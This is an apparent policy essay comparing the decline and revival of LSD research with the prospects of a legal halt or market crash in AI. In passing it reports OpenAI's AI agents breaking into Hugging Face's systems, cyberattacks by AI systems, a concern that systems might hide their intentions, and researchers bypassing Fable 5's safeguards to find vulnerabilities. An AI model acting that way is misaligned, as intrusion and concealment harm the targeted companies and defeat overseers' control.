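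The first setback for LSD research came from a law about medicines in general, the Drug Amendments of 1962, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. From 1963, anyone who wanted to test an unapproved drug on people had to send the FDA a research plan, with data on the drug's safety and manufacture. Only Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, had all the data for that drug. It decided to supply only hospital researchers with government backing, and told the FDA about its plans for them.

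Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had studied LSD since 1951, did not qualify. The FDA told him he could apply on his own, but he needed data from Sandoz, which refused to share it because it intended to remain the drug's only sponsor. A private company was therefore deciding who could do lawful research.

Sandoz was supporting about 70 LSD researchers by 1966. That April it withdrew from LSD research worldwide, and by May only nine American programmes remained. The FDA, the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the Veterans Administration arranged for 12 researchers to keep their supplies while applying in their own names. The NIMH took over the rest of Sandoz's stock.

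Sandoz's withdrawal is hard to classify as legal or commercial. Its patent had expired, so it had less to gain from the drug, but it cited growing misuse and bad publicity. The fall from 70 programmes to nine overstates the research lost, since some projects were already finishing and others could apply again.

### Drug law or disappointing results?

Historians disagree about what ended the field after 1966. Steven Novak, whom Oram disputes, wrote that Congress deliberately cut off nearly all LSD research that year. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* makes a milder claim, that strict drug laws and a 1971 United Nations treaty stigmatised the research and discouraged scientists. The treaty may have mattered because it left researchers with fewer countries to move to.

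Some evidence suggests that legal restriction discouraged researchers. In 1972 the magazine *Behavior Today* surveyed readers interested in psychedelics, and 81% called government red tape a "large" obstacle to research. The respondents were not necessarily researchers, and people with a complaint were probably more likely to answer. The FDA replied that it received few applications and that plenty of scientists were studying marijuana, which was also in Schedule I. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because so many people smoked marijuana that the government had its own reasons to want research.

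The 1970 Act required researchers to register with the attorney general as well as satisfy the FDA, which added a step. But Oram points out that if health officials supported an application, the attorney general could refuse it only on narrow grounds, such as a drug conviction or false information.

He puts more weight on the trials. The 1962 law required proof that a drug worked, which in practice meant comparing treated patients with a control group. Passie and van Elk (2026), in *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, reviewed 11 such studies from 1965 to 1977, eight of them on alcoholism. Many patients improved at first, but in most studies the benefit disappeared within weeks or months. This pattern was already fairly clear when the NIMH stopped funding psychedelic research in 1974.

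The tests may not have been fair. In *Efficacy and enlightenment*, Oram argued that controlled trials suited LSD badly because psychiatrists used it to assist psychotherapy and did not expect it to work like an ordinary medicine. It is also hard to hide from patients whether they have taken LSD. The new standard may have made the treatment itself worse. According to *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials*, researchers began to design trials with little or no psychotherapy, and two of the four LSD trials on alcoholism that the NIMH funded between 1963 and 1968 offered patients only occasional reassurance.

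That objection explains only some of the poor results, because trials with much more psychotherapy also found no lasting benefit. A well-known later analysis pooled six of the early trials and concluded that LSD did help alcoholics. Passie and van Elk criticise its statistics and cite a newer analysis in which the three best trials showed a benefit at the first check but none two or three months later.

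Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, concludes that several causes combined, including stricter rules for all drug research, disappointing trials and a lack of interest from drug companies. This explanation is more convincing than any single cause. The 1970 Act came too late to start the decline, and the weak results are enough to explain why public funding ended. The Act probably did more harm afterwards, when researchers who wanted to try again faced extra paperwork for a drug that no company was selling and few colleagues believed in.

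### A revival under the same law

Research resumed while the restrictions of 1970 were still in force. The DMT researcher had permission by 1991. In the late 1990s a small group of scientists began meeting informally to plan new studies, and in 2004 a psilocybin programme started at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers had little money and relied mostly on donors. Passie and van Elk cite a review that found no NIH-funded clinical trials of psychedelics between 2006 and 2020.

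The revival therefore began when a few donors and scientists acted on their own, with no change in the law and very little public money. A complete ban would have made it much harder, because the DMT study would have been a crime. But the law had also permitted research throughout the 1980s, and that was not enough to bring people back.

Encouraging early results then led investors to fund clinical trials, treatment centres and start-ups. Shares in many of the companies later lost much of their value. Passie and van Elk attribute this partly to the lack of strong, lasting benefits, and partly to difficulties with patents and the unpredictability of psychedelic experiences. The field's trials continued through this small commercial crash.

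The field seems to have lost some of its knowledge during the gap of more than 20 years, even though the early papers were still in libraries. Modern researchers took up the old method of one or two high doses, with eyeshades and music. But many assumed that the early trials were poorly designed and so, in Passie and van Elk's view, overlooked the warning that the benefits fade. Some of those trials had followed patients for a year or more and given the control group a different active drug to disguise who had received LSD. European therapists had also used lower doses as part of long courses of psychotherapy, and Passie and van Elk think the benefits of this approach might last longer. The papers were probably easier to misjudge because few experienced people were left to explain which results mattered.

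### Psilocybin in 2026

On 18 April 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up research on psychedelic treatments and decisions about approving them. The order does not approve any drug or give patients a right to one, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Psychedelics and the Executive Order* explains. Six days later the FDA announced priority vouchers for treatments of serious mental illness and said it had cleared new clinical research. It gave the vouchers to three companies studying psychedelics and aimed to decide on such applications within one or two months, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Shifts Policy to Accelerate Access to Psychedelic Drugs*.

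An order that a president signs quickly can lose much of its effect within months. Two psilocybin treatments for depression are now waiting for an FDA decision. The Usona Institute, a nonprofit in Wisconsin, had completed its application by 2 November (Psychedelic Alpha, *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens*, 2026). Compass Pathways, a company, announced a week later that it had completed its own (Kuntz, *NDA Submission Complete*, 2026). But the FDA has reportedly shelved the voucher programme, so both may face a longer, standard review (Psychiatric Times, *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin*, 2026).

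Results from trials of psilocybin for depression are still mixed. In Compass's latest trial, patients who took psilocybin scored 3.6 points better on a depression scale after six weeks than those who took a placebo. Compass called this clinically meaningful, but Passie and van Elk cite research suggesting that clinicians cannot notice a difference of about three points. Compass's patients had not improved on earlier treatments. Another study, of people whose depression was not treatment-resistant, found a difference of 12.3 points after about six weeks.

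Approval would matter for research as well as for patients. One criterion for Schedule I is that a drug has no accepted medical use, and Oram found that officials in 1970 treated FDA approval as proof of such use. The restriction partly sustained itself, because scientists needed trials to get a drug out of Schedule I, and Schedule I made trials harder. An approved psilocybin medicine would no longer meet that criterion. In *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, Parrish (2026) expects continued investor interest to depend on the medicine's price, insurance coverage and how easily patients can get it.

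## What does this history suggest about a legal halt or a market crash in AI?

Writers on AI policy use many of these cases to predict how long a legal halt to AI would last and whether the research would move abroad. Much of the argument dates from a 2023 online debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* (2023). The participants broadly agreed that in a successful halt, governments would forbid companies to train frontier models, meaning models more powerful than the best then available. Governments would also monitor advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part. Smaller models would stay legal.

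### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

Matthew Barnett sorts past moratoria into two groups in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Some ended quickly, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. Others became indefinite bans. Barnett's examples are human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests, where a 1958 moratorium became a treaty in 1963.

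He gives a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This range is his judgement, not a frequency calculated from past cases. He thinks a government could ban advanced AI outright. It could also keep extending a pause it had called temporary, and he cites Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident and ended up closing all its reactors. Or it could regulate so strictly that building advanced AI became impractical, for which he cites American nuclear power.

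Both nuclear examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Germany had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, so the 2011 moratorium revived an older policy that already had strong support. American reactor orders collapsed mainly because growth in electricity demand slowed. Gain-of-function research is also no longer a clear example of a short pause, since the government adopted permanent restrictions in July 2026. The rider against federal funding for embryo research is better evidence for Barnett's concern. It looks temporary, but Congress has renewed it every year since 1996.

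Research can also suffer long after a moratorium ends. The EU resumed approvals of genetically modified crops after about six years, but field trials never returned to their old level.

Barnett expects governments to extend an AI halt by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. He also worries about "compute overhang", the extra computing power that would build up during a halt. Companies could use it all at once afterward, so officials might fear a sudden jump in AI's abilities and keep postponing the end of the halt.

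The NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules in the 1970s without proof of safety, once the evidence suggested that an epidemic was unlikely. An AI halt would be easier to end if lawmakers specified in advance what evidence would be enough. However, scientists might find it harder to agree on that evidence for AI than for a familiar microbe.

### How much enforcement would a long halt need?

Barnett argues that maintaining a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Training gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation, so more and more people could afford to break the law. He wrote that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months.

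Suppose a ban makes training *k* times as expensive. If the price of computation halves every *h* years and the amount needed halves every *a* years, the cost returns to its old level after *t* years:

$$t = \frac{\log_2 k}{\frac{1}{h} + \frac{1}{a}}$$

Barnett imagined a ban that raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, so *k* is 11. In the table, *h* is 2.5 years and *a* is nine months.

| What happens to progress during the halt | Years until training costs what it did before |
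|---|---|
| Chips and methods keep improving at the old speed | About 2 |
| Methods improve at a quarter of the old speed | About 5 |
| Methods stop improving | About 9 |
| Chips and methods both improve at a tenth of the old speed | About 20 |

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, who blames regulation for the decline of nuclear power, expects a long halt to dramatically slow research on better methods, because money and talented people would move to other industries. His disagreement with Barnett depends heavily on this prediction. If Heninger is right, enforcement could stay manageable for much longer. The table also covers only cost, and a company that can afford to break a law may still obey it.

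Heninger argues that ordinary regulation has stopped individual technologies for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on. But his examples are weaker evidence for worldwide pauses. South Korea and China kept building reactors after the United States stopped. Human cloning has stayed rare almost everywhere, but few people wanted it. AI already has hundreds of millions of users.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Heninger reports that Barnett thinks gradually tightening regulation might hold back AI research for 50 years, and that only a much longer halt, such as 1,000 years, would need something more dramatic. Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties that fail usually go unsigned or don't work. He used an online forecasting tool that predicted the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, for 2040. Even with drastic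 limits on computing power, he could not get a date later than 2070.

### Would the research move?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose assumes that some countries would refuse to join a halt. She predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in those countries, often remotely. Others would start illegal laboratories at home and use chips abroad. Heninger expects less movement, because he thinks a centre of innovation crushed by regulation seldom re-forms in another country.

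In the earlier cases, companies and projects moved more readily than people did. BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, and French crop researchers ran trials in Britain and Argentina. American stem cell scientists found foreign co-authors, but few emigrated. Heninger suggests that the breakup of AT&T may have prevented some inventions by fragmenting the research community at Bell Labs. That is possible, but the lab's neural network research survived the breakup, and Yann LeCun later took his part of it to a university.

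Belrose's prediction is more plausible for AI than it would have been for stem cells, because an AI researcher in California can run experiments on chips in another country, while a biologist has to be near the cells. But that researcher is still subject to American law. Heninger points out that the United States claims wide jurisdiction and tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried even though he had moved his business to the Bahamas. Until 2008, German stem cell scientists also feared prosecution for work in colleagues' laboratories abroad. The threat of prosecution might keep many researchers from taking part remotely, but it would not stop foreign scientists.

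Belrose also expects companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models that use fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more efficiently. This seems likely, since Genentech's collaborators did something similar when they built the insulin gene from synthetic DNA.

### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often societies abandon powerful technologies. His examples in the essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Abandoned projects are easy to forget, and people often assume afterwards that such projects would never have worked.

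Some of his examples look more like disappointment than restraint. DARPA, for instance, redirected its Strategic Computing Initiative partly because some of its AI projects had gone badly. Another of his examples is an extreme chilling effect, in which people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Countries and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, that one institution controlled, or that the public disliked. Maas thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Most still are, because several companies compete and each can sell one model while developing the next. Public dislike may be the exception. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Democrats, who had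 just won back control of Congress, were stressing the need to regulate AI (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States briefly restricted two frontier models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time.

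The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in making the problem sound minor. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to provide computing power for joint research.

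The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The controls lasted less than three weeks and did not forbid training, so they probably did not cause a measurable fall in research.

But they also affected people and companies the order didn't cover. American customers lost access even though the order concerned only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Later that month, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group at first (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

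A June executive order set up a testing programme that was supposed to be voluntary. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it had become an involuntary licensing system in practice. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it.

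Secret rules are likely to discourage AI development, because companies cannot tell which models will get them into trouble. Developers of genetically modified crops faced similar uncertainty while they waited for new EU rules, and many cancelled projects. AI companies have more reason to continue, since they can use a new model internally even if they have to delay its release.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

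On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a court in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. Swenson reports that the groups cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity. An order against these companies would leave universities, smaller firms and foreign laboratories free to continue.

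The closest precedent is the 2010 injunction against federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. That case left scientists unsure about their funding for more than two years. AI companies are less likely to hold back during a court case, because a company that waits may lose its lead to a rival.

### What would a crash do to AI research?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large technology companies that run the biggest data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and had more than $4 trillion in debts and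 other commitments. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if people began to expect less revenue from AI, but it did not predict a crash.

Forecasts of how a crash would affect research are mostly informal. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI progress depends on better methods and rapid growth in computing power, both of which depend on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field.

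Suppose companies double their spending on computation every year, while the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. If a crash then halves spending and it stays at that level, companies will be buying as much computation as before after 2.5 years. Without the crash, they would by then have been buying about 11 times as much. This example exaggerates the effect of the crash, because spending could not have kept doubling for long.

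Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* also expects a crash to delay advanced AI by discouraging most investors. It adds that companies with enough money and conviction to continue could buy computing power very cheaply, and might speed up their research. The dot-com crash had a similarly uneven effect, since start-ups lost most of their funding while Google later bought unused fibre.

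A crash could also shift research towards China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that China could benefit in the long term if an AI bubble burst. RANE made a similar argument about the American restrictions of June 2026. Research could therefore move abroad after either a crash or legal restrictions. But Chinese companies might also lose customers and investors in a worldwide crash.

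### What would remain after each shock?

The table compares a crash with a law that bans training frontier models in the United States and its allies but leaves smaller models legal.

| | Legal halt | Market crash |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | All those in participating countries stop training new frontier models | Those that need outside money cut back most |
| University research | Continues on smaller models | Continues if public grants do |
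| Existing chips | Owners can use them for anything still legal | Stronger companies buy them cheaply |
| New chips | Keep improving unless the law covers them | Improve more slowly if sales collapse |
| Models anyone can download | Stay in use | Stay in use |
| Trained people | Move to legal AI work, other fields or other countries | Move to surviving companies, universities or other fields |

A legal halt and a market crash may differ most in their effect on chips. Most proposals for a halt do not cover chip research, according to Belrose. If chip performance at a given price kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. A crash would probably produce less of this overhang, since chipmakers would have less money for research and fewer reasons to expand.

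AI data centres would be less useful after a crash than the fibre left over from the dot-com boom. Companies can use fibre for decades, but Transformer reports that AI data centres may last only 3–5 years. Their chips, like the Lisp computers of the 1980s, are also poorly suited to most other computing.

Many of the new data centres are in remote places with cheap land and electricity. Shane Greenstein, a business professor at Harvard, told Transformer that this limits their other uses. One reader replied that distance hardly matters for most chatbots, giving figures of about 51 milliseconds for a signal's round trip between San Francisco and New Orleans and about half a second for ChatGPT to start answering. Survivors of a crash could therefore use these data centres to run existing models, as well as for research, for the few years before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

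### Would safety research shrink too?

A market crash could reduce research on making AI safe as well as research on making it more capable, because some safety research is funded by technology fortunes. Redwood Research, for example, has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026.

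Future donations may depend even more on AI companies. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion for all causes. If the assets lost half their value, 10% would still be $18.5 billion, far more than the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give away in 2026. A crash might therefore reduce the expected growth of safety research funding more than its current level, although the donors may give less than 10% and spend most of it on other causes.

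*AI stocks could crash* warns that donors' capital could halve, because other investments would probably fall at the same time. People who had warned about AI might also look foolish for a while, which would make new policy harder to pass. Organisations can protect themselves by saving during the boom, as the main American AI association did in the 1980s.

A legal halt would threaten safety research in another way. Belrose expects governments to require approval for safety research, since studying how to control a model can also make it more capable. Researchers would also have to test their ideas on older models. She thinks this would repeat the years before 2020, when there were no powerful language models to study. In her view, the theories researchers produced then proved mostly irrelevant. Supporters of a halt reply that it would give safety research time to catch up. Alexander describes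 a compromise in which companies would pause just before AI became dangerous, so that researchers had advanced models to study, but he notes that perhaps nobody would recognise the right moment.

Germany's federal government continued to fund nuclear safety research after the country decided to close its reactors, so a legal halt need not end safety work. But German experts still lack accident simulations for the new reactor types that other countries are developing. AI safety researchers could face the same problem much sooner, because AI models change faster than reactors.

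### Where AI differs from the earlier fields

Software is much easier to copy than a reactor or a cell line. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it ran on computers the company controlled or rented. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. Soviet scientists needed four years to build an atomic bomb even with a detailed description of the American design, whereas someone who downloads an AI model has a working copy at once. A ban on training would therefore leave existing models in use. The Bank of England, as quoted by Dow Jones, warns that people can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

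Chips are easier to control. Heninger notes that at several stages of production, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips. LSD research shrank quickly in 1966 after its only supplier withdrew. But researchers would keep the chips they already had, and Alexander expects countries cut off from foreign chips to eventually make good enough ones.

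Governments also want AI more than they wanted most other technologies. Belrose compares the competition to the race for nuclear weapons and doubts that every major country would give up such a large military and economic advantage. Heninger replies that politicians have heard grand promises about many technologies and cannot know that the promises about AI will come true. His argument has weakened since 2023 because AI has become far more capable. A government might also stop private companies while continuing its own research, much as American weapons laboratories kept training specialists after the reactor market collapsed. In a crash, a government that wanted AI could replace some of the lost investment.

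None of the earlier fields could automate part of its own research, as AI companies now do. Nuclear engineering suffered when experienced people left and universities closed the departments that trained their successors. A saved AI model would still be usable after its developers left, and it could help newcomers learn skills that would otherwise disappear. It could also keep finding cheaper training methods with many fewer human researchers, which would weaken Heninger's argument that progress would slow during a long halt. Running the model still takes chips and electricity, so a crash would limit this work unless surviving companies or governments paid for it. A legal halt would limit it only if the law also restricted how people used existing models.
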